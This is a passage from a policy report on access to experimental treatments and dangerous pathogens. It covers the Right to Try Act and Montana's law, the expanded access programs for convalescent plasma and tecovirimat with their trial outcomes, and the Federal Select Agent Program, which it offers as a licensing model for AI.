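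Rogers thought the majority had misdescribed the right the patients were claiming, which was a right to try to save their own lives. In her view, the dangers of the drug should count only at the next stage, when the government has to justify its restriction. She also thought the majority had confused what is necessary with what is sufficient. A driver heading for a cliff needs to brake even though the car may not stop in time. SCOTUSblog described a deep rift in the court over how to define a newly claimed right. The definition largely settled the result, since there is far more historical support for a right to save one's life than for a right to take untested drugs. But the majority pointed out that the broad definition could force courts to apply strict scrutiny to any law that affects a person's means of survival, however remote the chance of success.

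Winning the case would not have guaranteed patients the drug, because constitutional rights of this kind restrain the government, and a company could still have refused to supply it. The Alliance claimed only a right to decide whether to seek access, though the majority asked in passing whether the Alliance's argument from necessity would also let patients force companies to supply them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2008, according to the docket on Certpool.

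### What the 2018 Act removes and what it keeps

The majority had suggested that the Alliance take its arguments to Congress and FDA. Supporters of a right to try also went to state legislatures. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian-leaning policy group in Arizona, reports in *Oklahoma Signs Right to Try 2.0 Into Law* (2026) that 41 states passed laws based on its proposal before President Trump signed the federal Right to Try Act on May 30, 2018. The Act is in the U.S. Code under *Investigational drugs for use by eligible patients*.

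To qualify, a patient must have a life-threatening disease and have exhausted the approved treatments. A doctor must certify this and that the patient cannot join a trial of the drug. The doctor must be in good standing with the licensing body and may not take direct payment from the manufacturer for certifying the patient. The patient, or a legal representative, must consent in writing.

To qualify under the Act, a drug must have completed a phase 1 trial. Its maker must also have applied for approval or be testing the drug in a trial meant to provide the main evidence that it works. The Act excludes drugs that FDA has approved for any use, drugs under a clinical hold and drugs whose makers have stopped developing them. It therefore covers fewer drugs than expanded access.

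If the patient and the drug both qualify, the company can send the drug to the doctor without applying to FDA or an ethics board. Nobody outside the treatment then has to check the dose or the monitoring plan, which FDA sometimes corrects under expanded access. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* reports opponents' concern that losing FDA's suggestions could make treatment less safe. The Act also lifts FDA's detailed rules on informed consent without specifying what the doctor has to explain.

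Companies can still refuse to provide a drug. FDA's rules on labeling, promotion and charging for unapproved drugs still apply, so a company can recover its direct costs but cannot make a profit.

Congress tried to make companies more willing to provide drugs by protecting them from lawsuits and from the consequences of bad results. A patient cannot sue the manufacturer over a drug supplied in compliance with the Act. Doctors and pharmacists get the same protection unless they acted with gross negligence, recklessness or intent to harm. Nobody is liable for deciding not to provide a drug.

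FDA may not use a patient's outcome to delay or count against the drug's approval unless the company asks it to consider the outcome or FDA determines that the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety. The director of the responsible FDA center, or someone more senior, must make that determination, and the agency must give the company written notice with a public health justification. Under expanded access, patients' outcomes had rarely delayed or counted against a drug's approval.

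### How often patients have used it

The Act requires companies to send FDA a yearly summary, but FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) set the first deadline more than four years after the law took effect. The first published figure therefore covers the whole period from May 2018 to the end of 2022. Before that, the public had to rely on patients who came forward. According to RAPS, two patients had done so after the first year.

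The table compares the counts in FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* with the number of single-patient expanded access applications that FDA allowed. It excludes applications that doctors and companies added to an existing file.

| Period | Drugs supplied under Right to Try (calendar years) | Single-patient expanded access applications allowed (fiscal years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2022 | 12, from May 30, 2018 | 1,743 in 2019; 9,201 in 2020; 2,248 in 2021; 2,353 in 2022 |
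| 2023 | 4 | 2,261 |
| 2024 | 5 | Not yet published |

The expanded access column counts applications, each for one patient, while the Right to Try column counts drugs, each of which may have gone to one patient or to hundreds. The yearly Right to Try figures add up to 21, but the number of different drugs may be lower, because a drug that patients received in both 2023 and 2024 would appear twice.

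Companies have to tell FDA how many patients they treated, how many doses they supplied, what the drug was for and which serious side effects they know of. FDA publishes only the number of drugs, sorted by whether it used the patients' outcomes in its reviews. So far, FDA has not used the outcomes for any of the drugs and no company has asked it to, which means these treatments have added nothing to the official evidence on whether the drugs are safe or work.

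President Trump has repeatedly credited the Act with saving thousands of lives. When FactCheck.org asked for evidence while preparing *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026), the White House provided none, and FDA did not respond to a request for the number of patients. The Goldwater Institute does not know the number and blames privacy laws. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told FactCheck.org that there had been a handful of reported cases and certainly not thousands of patients. Supporting the claim would require data on how many patients received a drug and how they would have fared without it, and nobody has published either.

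Use of the state laws is even harder to trace because FDA's summary covers only the federal Act. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns to limit federal power, reports that at least 78 patients in Texas received an experimental cancer treatment after that state's law took effect. If that is correct, the Texas law may have reached more patients than anyone has documented under the federal Act.

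### Why so few companies and doctors use it

The FDA already allowed nearly all expanded access requests, so few patients stood to gain from bypassing it. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who testified to the Senate about an early version of the bill, told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely than the agency to refuse a request.

The Act addresses only some of the reasons companies refuse to provide experimental drugs, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Congress dealt with liability and the use of patients' outcomes but could not supply more doses or staff. Companies may also refuse because they cannot profit. The Alliance had complained in its lawsuit that the ban on profits kept many companies from offering drugs early, and the Act preserved that ban.

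Companies that agree to provide unapproved drugs nearly always go through FDA. Scarce supply and the ban on profits can explain why few patients get these drugs at all, but not why companies choose FDA's route, because both limits also apply to expanded access. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a working group on compassionate use at New York University, told FactCheck.org that a company that needs FDA's approval to sell its drug has little incentive to avoid the agency when giving the drug away. Johnson & Johnson requires FDA oversight because the agency may have safety data that nobody else has, and Pfizer also supports oversight.

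Doctors also appear to prefer expanded access. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46 percent had tried to use expanded access and 14 percent had tried Right to Try. The survey counted attempts, so it does not show how many patients got a drug by either route. The American Society of Clinical Oncology, the main US association of cancer doctors, opposes right-to-try laws because it thinks they remove protections without improving access.

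None of this measures how often companies refused patients who asked under the Act, because nobody has to record refusals. The evidence supports only a narrow lesson, that removing one required approval changes little when another party controls the supply. Congress removed a review that seldom stopped anyone and left the most important decision, whether to supply the drug, to manufacturers, many of which preferred to keep the review.

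### The supporters' case

Supporters can point to an indirect benefit. Jeffrey Singer of the libertarian Cato Institute, who backed the 2018 law, now says it failed to deliver access but argues that the campaign made expanded access better known and pushed FDA to simplify its application. Bateman-House, a critic of the law, agrees that the campaign raised awareness. Expanded access requests rose from 1,757 in fiscal year 2016, according to RAPS, to 2,398 in 2023. But they were already rising before the federal Act, and FDA introduced its shorter form in 2016, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the growth came from the campaign.

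A newer argument concerns gene therapies designed for one person's mutation, a kind of treatment that did not exist when the campaign began. Such a therapy cannot complete an ordinary phase 1 trial because there is nobody else to test it on, so it falls outside the 2018 Act. In May 2026 Oklahoma became the 18th state to pass a law for these individualized treatments, again based on the Goldwater Institute's model.

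A federal bill followed on June 8. It would cover life-threatening and severely debilitating conditions, according to Sen. Ron Johnson's *Sen. Johnson Introduces Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* (2026). Patients would need a doctor's recommendation and would have to consider the approved treatments, but would no longer have to exhaust them. Manufacturers could still refuse requests, and could recover their direct costs but not make a profit.

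The Goldwater Institute's *Congress Introduces Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* (2026) supports the bill by citing the Riley family of Arizona, whose daughters had metachromatic leukodystrophy, a rare genetic brain disease. The parents raised half a million dollars and temporarily moved the family to Italy so that the youngest could receive a gene therapy. Their case shows the expense and disruption a family can face when a treatment is available abroad but not at home. It is weaker evidence about therapies made for a single patient, since Italian doctors were already offering this one to children with the disease.

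The supporters' argument is still stronger here than in 2018. A laboratory that designs a treatment for a particular patient has usually agreed to help already, so FDA may be the remaining obstacle. How much the new laws would change depends on how often FDA stops such treatments. It can already allow a single patient to take a drug in early testing, and the institute's two announcements give no count of patients FDA turned away.

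The Trump administration has also tried to extend the Act to psychedelic drugs. An executive order of April 18, 2026, *Accelerating Medical Treatments for Serious Mental Illness*, told FDA and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to create a way for eligible patients to get these drugs, including compounds of ibogaine, a plant-derived psychedelic. This route requires consent from more parties than the original one. Drug Topics' *Executive Order Aims to Expand Therapies for Serious Mental Illness* (2026) notes that manufacturers must agree to take part and that doctors need new DEA authorizations, because these drugs are in the most tightly controlled legal class. The order cannot change the Act's eligibility rules, and Psychedelics Today's *Whitehouse Directs FDA, HHS and VA to Expand Psychedelic Research Pathways* considers it unsettled whether ibogaine meets them, given its known safety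 concerns.

### Montana's market for experimental drugs

Montana has gone much further than the federal Act. In 2023 it opened its right-to-try law to people who are not terminally ill, but according to Gizmodo the law gave clinics no formal process for supplying the drugs. The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) created licenses for "experimental treatment centers", and the state's final rules took effect in July 2026.

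A company whose drug has been through early testing can now pay $12,500 to have a review board consider it. In *Montana's plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*, Hamzelou (2026) notes that this testing can involve as few as ten healthy people. If the board approves, the company can sell the drug through a licensed center at a price it chooses. Patients need only have evaluated other approved options, according to *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*. Board members must not have conflicts of interest involving the centers they review, but each center sets up or hires its own board, so a strict board could lose work to a lenient one.

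The scheme lets companies make a profit, which the federal Act did not. It may attract companies that would rather sell a drug now than spend years seeking FDA approval. Such companies have less reason than Pfizer or Johnson & Johnson to want the agency involved. The law firm Goodwin (2026) asks whether a parallel system for approving medicines is emerging. But a state cannot suspend federal drug law, and the federal exemption covers only patients with life-threatening diseases and companies that charge no more than their direct costs. A company that sells to healthier customers at a profit is probably relying on the FDA not to intervene.

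The first approval came within about two months of the final rules, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026), which excerpts a *Missoulian* newspaper story. The story quotes a forecast of ten or more submissions over the following year. Hamzelou expected the first treatment center to open around the end of 2026.

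## What access programs for convalescent plasma and tecovirimat showed

Expanded access usually helps one patient at a time, but in two recent outbreaks it became the main way for Americans to get a treatment. In 2020, more than 100,000 COVID-19 patients enrolled in a program for convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood donated by people who have recovered from an infection. In 2022, expanded access was the only permitted way to get tecovirimat, a smallpox drug, for mpox (then called monkeypox). In large randomized trials, which assign treatment by chance, patients who received either treatment did no better than those in the comparison groups.

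### The Mayo Clinic's plasma program

In March 2020 there was no proven drug for COVID-19, so hospitals began asking FDA for permission, one patient at a time, to use plasma from people who had recovered. Doctors hoped the antibodies in it would help sick patients fight the virus. *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* (Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) mentions a New York institution that made 45 emergency requests in two weeks. Each request took staff time at both the hospital and FDA.

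On April 3 the Mayo Clinic, a nonprofit hospital group, opened a national program as an alternative to these requests. Any licensed US doctor could join by registering on a website and agreeing to follow the treatment plan. Mayo's ethics board acted for every hospital, and all of them used the same consent form, available in eight languages. Pregnant women and prisoners, whom trials often leave out, could take part. When hospitals filled up, the organizers shortened the data forms.

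The organizers had planned for 5,000 patients, but by August 23 doctors had enrolled 105,717 at 2,211 hospitals and given plasma to 94,287. Hispanic patients made up 37 percent of those enrolled and 18.5 percent of the US population; for Black patients, the figures were 18 and 13 percent. Both groups were also more likely to be in hospital with severe COVID-19, so these figures do not show whether access matched need. The program reached only one patient in Vermont and nine in Wyoming. Still, Senefeld and colleagues argue that most of the patients could not have got plasma in a trial, because only a few institutions were running one.

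Doctors in the program also reported serious reactions that occurred within six hours of a transfusion. Reviewers linked 597 of these reactions to the plasma, fewer than one for every 100 transfusions. Within 30 days, 25.2 percent of the patients had died.

### What data without a control group can show

The program had no control group of similar untreated patients, so its death rate cannot show whether plasma helped. For example, if 250 of 1,000 treated patients die, the effect of the treatment depends on how many would have died without it, which nobody observed.

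| Deaths without the treatment (unknown) | Deaths the program records | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 250 | 50 lives saved |
| 250 | 250 | None |
| 200 | 250 | 50 extra deaths |

Some harms are easier to detect. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 patients have a severe allergic reaction within minutes of the transfusion. Hospital patients rarely have such reactions without a trigger, so doctors can attribute nearly all of them to the plasma. But the harm has to be fairly common, because a group of 1,000 will probably include no case of one that affects one patient in 10,000. It also has to look different from the disease. Both transfusions and COVID-19 can injure the lungs, so if a patient's breathing gets worse two days after a transfusion, the doctor cannot easily tell which caused it.

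A randomized trial found a difference in serious adverse events that the Mayo program could not have detected, because the program had no comparison group. Bégin, Callum and colleagues (2021), in *Convalescent plasma for hospitalized patients with COVID-19*, assigned 940 patients to plasma or standard care in a 2:1 ratio. Serious adverse events occurred in 33.4 percent of the plasma group and 26.4 percent of the standard-care group. Without the comparison, doctors would have seen only that a third of very sick patients had serious complications, which would not have surprised anyone. The finding is not certain, because doctors knew who had received plasma and this may have affected what they reported. A much larger British trial found no material harm.

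### The comparison behind the emergency authorization

Mayo's researchers looked for a substitute for a control group in their own data. Antibody levels varied across donated plasma, and in the first months hospitals had no readily available test to select the plasma with the most antibodies. If antibodies helped, patients who happened to get plasma with high levels should have died less often than those who got plasma with low levels.

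Joyner, Carter and colleagues compared 3,082 patients in *Convalescent plasma antibody levels and the risk of death from covid-19*. They found that 22.3 percent of patients died within 30 days after plasma with high antibody levels, 27.4 percent after medium levels and 29.6 percent after low levels. The benefit of high over low antibody levels appeared only in patients who had not been on a ventilator.

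This pattern could reflect a working treatment or differences between the patients. FactCheck.org's *Trump, Hahn Mischaracterize Data on COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (2020) cites a Johns Hopkins University review of an early version of the analysis. The reviewers noted that over time the plasma became stronger, the patients became younger and healthier, and more of them received the antiviral remdesivir. Strong plasma may therefore have gone more often to patients who would have done better anyway.

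The program's death rates show how large this effect could be. Of the patients who enrolled in April and got plasma, 36.0 percent died within 30 days, compared with 22.3 percent of those who enrolled in June. Suppose that plasma has no effect, and that 80 of every 100 patients who got strong plasma enrolled in June and 20 in April, with the numbers reversed for weak plasma. About 25 of 100 patients would then die after strong plasma and 33 of 100 after weak plasma. The plasma would look effective even though the whole difference came from the date of treatment. Mayo's researchers adjusted for the differences between patients that they had recorded, but they could not adjust for any others.

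On August 23, 2020, FDA issued an emergency use authorization, which let hospitals give plasma without enrolling patients in the program. Such an authorization requires only evidence that a treatment may be effective, and FDA scientists wrote that randomized trials were still necessary. President Trump nevertheless announced that plasma had been proven to reduce deaths by 35 percent. FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that if the data held up, 35 of every 100 sick people would have been saved.

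The government never made clear which data the 35 percent came from. One likely source is the early version of Mayo's analysis, in which 13.7 percent of patients given the weakest plasma died within seven days, compared with 8.9 percent of those given the strongest. That is a relative reduction of 35 percent, but it means fewer than five fewer deaths per 100 patients. On those numbers, Hahn had exaggerated the effect about sevenfold. The analysis also compared strong plasma with weak plasma, so it didn't estimate how many people plasma saved compared with no plasma. Hahn apologized the next day and said the criticism was entirely justified.

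The COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines Panel (2020), convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reviewed the same evidence a week later and found it insufficient to recommend for or against plasma. In FDA's own analysis, strong plasma had no overall advantage over weak plasma after seven days, and a difference appeared only among patients who were not on a ventilator.

### RECOVERY and the American trials

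The largest test of plasma was RECOVERY, a British randomized trial of several COVID-19 treatments at 177 hospital organizations of the National Health Service. Between May 2020 and January 2021, its researchers assigned 11,558 patients either to usual care or to usual care plus plasma with high antibody levels. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* reported that 24 percent of patients in both groups died within 28 days (1,399 of 5,795 with plasma and 1,408 of 5,763 without). The result is statistically compatible with a reduction in deaths of at most about 7 percent. Plasma also did not get patients home sooner or keep them off ventilators.

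These patients had been ill for a median of nine days. The researchers had planned separate analyses of those with shorter illnesses, in whom antibodies might work better, and those who had not yet made their own antibodies. They found no benefit in either group. As trial results came in, FDA limited its authorization to plasma with high antibody levels in February 2021, then narrowed it again in December to patients with weakened immune systems.

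RECOVERY found no sign that convalescent plasma prevents deaths in hospital patients. Supporters of the American effort still credit it with saving many lives. *Estimates of Actual and Potential Lives Saved in the United States* puts the number between 16,187 and 66,160, depending on the assumptions in its model. Any such estimate depends on the assumption that plasma prevents deaths.

The New York Times' *As Trump Praises Plasma, Researchers Struggle to Finish Critical Studies* (2020) reported that at least ten randomized trials of convalescent plasma in the United States had together enrolled only a few hundred people by August. A Boston trial had enrolled one of its 220 planned patients, and a Long Island trial had enrolled about 80 of 500. Many patients and doctors avoided the trials because they could get plasma from the Mayo program.

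The trials faced other obstacles besides the program. Several were in the Northeast, where the outbreak faded soon after they opened, and researchers at Columbia University flew plasma to Brazil to find enough patients. R. Scott Wright, who helped run the Mayo program, also blamed early plasma shortages and the difficulty of predicting where the virus would spread next. Nobody has measured how many volunteers the program drew away, so its effect relative to these other obstacles is unknown.

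The plasma program had received $48 million in federal funds by August. In *The Limits of Individualism*, the bioethicist David Magnus argued that the government should have spent the money on a randomized trial, which would already have shown whether plasma worked. He described a problem of the commons in which each doctor understandably wants to try something for a patient with little to lose, but if every doctor does so, nobody learns whether it works. An FDA spokeswoman told the Times that the program was meant to fill the gap until trials could start, not to replace them.

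Enrollment figures support Magnus's view. The Mayo program had enrolled 24,592 patients by the end of May 2020, more than twice as many as RECOVERY needed. If doctors had assigned half of them to usual care, the United States might have had an answer that summer, before FDA issued its authorization. This is a best case, since some patients would have refused and some small hospitals might not have joined. The trial would also have tested plasma of mixed strength, so it would not have shown whether strong plasma worked.

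RECOVERY had a control group and, like the Mayo program, used short online forms, so a program can include a control group and still be simple enough for busy hospitals. When supplies are short, a control group doesn't have to reduce the number of people treated. If there is only enough plasma for half the patients, choosing who gets it by lottery treats as many people as any other method.

The emergency authorization may have made trials even harder to run. David Boulware, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, told FactCheck.org that people who had heard the 35 percent claim would want plasma and avoid trials. Arturo Casadevall, a senior author of the Mayo study, supported the authorization because well-funded hospitals could already get plasma, while understaffed hospitals in underserved communities had struggled with the program's paperwork, even though its organizers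 had tried to keep it simple.

### Tecovirimat in the mpox outbreak

Mpox is a viral disease related to smallpox that causes painful sores. When it began spreading in the United States in May 2022, the government already had a stockpile of tecovirimat, a drug FDA had approved for smallpox in 2018, in case of a smallpox attack or outbreak. According to *From neglected to notoriety*, a review of mpox research, the approval relied on animal studies and safety data from 359 healthy adults. Researchers could not test the drug on smallpox patients because there had been none for decades.

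Doctors had reason to want tecovirimat for mpox too. At least 90 percent of treated animals with mpox survived, according to the review *Monkeypox*, though the drug worked less well when treatment started late. European and British regulators had approved it for mpox in January 2022, before the outbreak. But in the United States it was available for mpox only through expanded access, as O’Laughlin, Tobolowsky and colleagues (2022) explain in *Clinical Use of Tecovirimat (Tpoxx) for Treatment of Monkeypox*. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a single treatment plan that doctors across the country could use.

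Unlike smallpox, mpox had living patients, so researchers could test whether the drug worked in people. One argument for keeping it under such a program was that routine prescribing could have made this research harder. Magnus describes how doctors prescribed hydroxychloroquine, an approved malaria drug, for COVID-19 without waiting for evidence, which threatened recruitment for the trials.

Resistance was another reason for caution. Tecovirimat blocks a protein that the virus needs to spread from cell to cell. A mutation in the gene for that protein can make the virus resistant, and resistant virus has already appeared in laboratory tests, according to the review *Mpox*. Each treated patient is another chance for resistance to develop. A resistant strain could then infect people who never took the drug and leave them without a treatment. If the drug has little or no benefit, little or nothing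 offsets this risk to third parties.

### Paperwork and who got the drug

The CDC program's requirements were a burden even for large hospitals. *Navigating the expanded access investigational new drug protocol for tecovirimat* (Mgbako, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a private and a public hospital system in New York City together built a new process to handle the regulations and get the drug to patients quickly. A small clinic would have found that harder. *Tecovirimat use among patients with monkeypox (mpox) in Alameda County, California* (Ouyang, Shemsu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the county had no public health clinic of its own, so its health department worked with local doctors who served the communities with the most mpox.

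The share of mpox patients who received tecovirimat varied widely by place. In New York City, about 1,200 of 3,740 patients (32.4 percent) received it. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, 311 of 465 (67 percent) did. Paperwork may explain part of this gap, but doctors in the two places may also have disagreed about who needed the drug, or their patients may have differed in how ill they were.

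Treatment rates in New York also differed by race. *Racial and Socioeconomic Equity of Tecovirimat Treatment during the 2022 Mpox Emergency* (Lash, Latham and colleagues, 2023) reports that 38.8 percent of White patients got the drug, compared with 31.3 percent of Black patients, 31.0 percent of Hispanic patients and 30.1 percent of Asian patients and others. *Association of Tecovirimat Therapy With Mpox Symptom Improvement* reports no difference by race in King County, so the federal rules did not make New York's gap unavoidable.

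The lower rate among Black patients was probably not due to less need. *The CDC Domestic Mpox Response* reported that Black people accounted for 33 percent of US cases but 33 of the 38 deaths recorded by early March 2023.

### What doctors learned from treating mpox patients

CDC set up its tecovirimat program to provide treatment and classed it as "nonresearch". Researchers who wanted to know how patients fared had to collect much of the information themselves. In King County, they tried to contact all 465 patients, reached 171 and enrolled 115, about a quarter of the total. Patients who answered the phone may have recovered differently from those who did not.

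Medical records provided clearer evidence on safety. *Clinical Characteristics and Outcomes of Patients Treated with Tecovirimat for Mpox Disease* covers 708 patients at New York health systems. Of these patients, 14 percent had side effects and 1 percent had severe adverse events. Placebo-controlled trials later confirmed that patients tolerated the drug well.

The early evidence that tecovirimat helped proved unreliable. In several studies, most patients improved while taking the drug and had recovered after the 14-day course, but most of these studies had no control group, according to the review *Monkeypox Virus*. Mpox was also rarely fatal in the United States, where CDC had counted 42 deaths among 30,395 cases by May 2023, or about one in 700. Nearly all treated patients would therefore have been expected to survive even if the drug had no effect.

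### PALM007 and STOMP

The US and Congolese governments began the PALM007 trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo in October 2022, two months after US cases peaked. They tested tecovirimat against clade I, one of the two main types of the mpox virus. The researchers randomly assigned 597 patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which was given. Tecovirimat did not heal the sores faster or reduce deaths, according to *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026*, a review of the evidence.

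NIH sponsored a second trial, STOMP, which tested tecovirimat against clade II, the type behind the 2022 outbreak. *Current Clinical Trials for the Monkeypox Virus* describes a plan to enroll 530 patients, with two on tecovirimat for each one on placebo. Patients would take pills for 14 days and record their pain and the state of their sores every day. *Evaluating the advancements and efficacies in pharmacological Mpox treatments* reports that an interim analysis found no difference in healing time or pain, and that the trial ended early.

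Two more placebo-controlled trials in patients with clade II mpox gave the same result. UNITY enrolled 480 participants in Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland, and the other trial took place in Britain. Four negative trials on several continents make it unlikely that tecovirimat speeds recovery for most patients.

The STOMP and PALM007 results do not rule out a benefit for some patients. Most people in STOMP started tecovirimat more than five days into their illness, according to *Mpox 2022 to 2025 Update*, and secondary analyses of both trials suggest that the drug might help patients who start early or prevent some severe cases. Such findings are weak evidence when the main result is negative, because researchers who examine enough subgroups will probably find an apparent benefit in one of them by chance.

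The CDC program reached patients months before any trial could have produced results. There is less evidence that it held back research than that the plasma program did. It may have drawn some patients away from trials, but new cases were also falling, which would have slowed recruitment anyway.

STOMP's organizers combined access with research by guaranteeing tecovirimat to patients with severe disease or badly weakened immune systems, to children, and to pregnant or nursing women who chose it after discussing the risks. Other participants had a one-in-three chance of getting a placebo. Because the sickest patients all received the drug, the trial had no control group for them. Among the Americans who died of mpox and whose medical history CDC knew, 94 percent had immune systems weakened by HIV. Neither STOMP nor the CDC program could show whether tecovirimat saves such patients.

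## Licensed access to dangerous pathogens

Patients who took plasma or tecovirimat bore most of the risk themselves, but much of the danger from laboratory work with anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus falls on people outside the laboratory, as it does with dual-use AI. The United States licenses this work through the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). Select agents are pathogens and toxins the government has listed because they could severely threaten people, animals or plants.

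### How licensing began

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of research cultures. No US law prevented him from owning them. The supplier sold only to established laboratories, so Harris used a false letterhead. Staff became suspicious when he phoned to complain about slow delivery, and police later found the vials unopened in his car. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud. In *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, Morse (2015), who works at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that drafted the first framework, traces the current rules to this case.

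A 1996 law created the list of select agents, and from April 1997 laboratories had to register if they shipped or received a listed agent, but not if they only kept one. CDC's record of laboratories was therefore probably incomplete when, after the letter attacks of 2001, the FBI asked for the names of all those holding anthrax bacteria. Congress then barred several categories of people from possessing select agents and set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for possessing any biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research. A 2002 law extended registration to everyone who possesses a listed agent.

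### How a laboratory and its staff get access

The list had 65 entries in early 2015, according to Morse. Officials consider how badly an agent harms people, how contagious it is and whether treatments exist, and they review the list at least every two years. A federal panel placed 13 agents in "Tier 1", the group with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, and extra security rules apply to them.

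An institution registers for the specific agents it wants to use. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the program's lessons for AI regulation, describes the requirements. The institution must pass an initial inspection and have written plans for preventing theft, protecting staff from infection and responding to incidents. It must renew its registration every three years, and inspectors also visit between renewals, often unannounced. Certain experiments, such as making an agent resistant to drugs, need separate approval from senior officials. By late 2021 the program had prevented about ten such experiments.

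Each staff member who will handle the agents also needs clearance. Once the institution decides that the person has a legitimate need, the person sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI for a "security risk assessment". The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) describes searches of criminal, immigration, military, mental health and terrorism records. The law bars, among others, people under indictment for or convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, people dishonorably discharged from the armed forces and anyone who has been committed to a mental institution. A scientist who has used marijuana in the past year can fail the assessment even in a state that allows it. The FBI sends its findings to CDC or APHIS, which grants or denies access.

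This check screens for reasons to exclude someone, while the employer judges scientific need. Germany relies more on qualifications. Scientists there must meet educational requirements and hold a state license to work with dangerous pathogens, under a framework that dates back to 1900. The country passed no new biosecurity law after 2001.

### Who is approved and what goes wrong

The program's latest annual report, published in September 2025, gives these figures for 2024.

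| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 230 |
| People with active risk assessments | 8,902 |
| People denied access | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reports of theft | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 9 |
| Reports of release | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

Refusals have always been rare. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and found 500 people ineligible, or about 0.6 percent. Some people go through the check more than once, so the share of individuals refused is probably higher. Like FDA's record on expanded access, the rate also excludes people who never apply. The grounds for exclusion are public, so people who expect to fail have little reason to apply.

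None of the 273 releases caused illness or spread infection. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, and the institution recovered the material in the ninth case. Earlier data are similar. Morse cites a review of 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010, none of which involved theft. Laboratories made 3,412 transfers in that period and lost one shipment, which the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a shipping facility. But these counts include only what laboratories noticed and reported, so they are better evidence about accidents than about scientists misusing material in their care.

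The 2024 figures understate how common penalties are. By 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered, the program had suspended or revoked about ten registrations. Anderson-Samways and Acharya take this as a sign that the program has reduced risky behavior. They also cite interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked with the program and so were likely to think well of it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that violations of the rules on restricted experiments led to civil penalties in two cases, ranging from $40,000 to $1 million.

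The licensed community has shrunk. At the end of 2012 there were more than 400 licensed facilities and about 13,200 approved people, and by 2024 the number of people had fallen by about a third. Some laboratories may have left because of the rules, but institutions may also have given up stocks they did not need, or stopped needing a license because officials removed an agent from the list.

The list limits what licensing can achieve. Many select agents occur in nature, so controlling laboratories does not cut off every source. The list also covers only known pathogens, not ones someone might engineer. Canada adds a risk test to its list and also requires a license for potentially dangerous work on new pathogens. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend a similar combination for AI, with licenses for both developing and using high-risk systems.

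### What the rules cost research

Scientists complained about the cost from the start. In *Sweeping controls on select agents*, Brickley reported a December 2002 government estimate that compliance would cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. In 2010, M. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made the best-known attempt to measure how the controls affected research.

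They counted research papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after 2002, leaving out review articles and other papers that the rules would not affect. They then divided the counts by US research funding, using figures from two databases of government grants. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not a select agent. The first two columns of figures below come from Morse, and the last is calculated from them.

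| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper after 2002, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarized this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. Some of it would probably have happened without the laws, since *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

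Even the adjusted figures do not isolate the effect of the regulations, because the laws coincided with a surge of money for research on bioterrorism and the study cannot separate their effects. New grants take years to produce papers, so a surge temporarily lowers the number of papers per dollar under any rules. Morse adds that the study did not account for a possible shift to more expensive work, such as animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also making researchers pay more of their salaries from grants, though that would have affected research on *Klebsiella* too. Papers are also a crude measure of output, since a vaccine trial and a short laboratory note count the same.

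The total number of papers on both select agents rose after 2002, and several of the harms that critics had predicted did not appear. New scientists entered the field, and work spread across more institutions instead of concentrating in a few. However, many of the newcomers soon left, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Some of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

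Interviews give a better idea of how the rules slowed people down. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant spoke to Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Hensley needed about a month to get into the highest-security laboratory in 1998, but by 2010 newcomers needed six to nine months of checks before they could even begin training in a lower-security one. The Army has its own rules on top of the federal ones, so civilian laboratories may have been quicker.

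The restrictions harmed some patients more directly. Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* described how clearance requirements had halted an Arizona microbiologist's research into an epidemic of valley fever, a lung disease that affected 50,000 people a year. By 2015, the fungus that causes it was no longer on the select-agent list.

### Foreign scientists and partners

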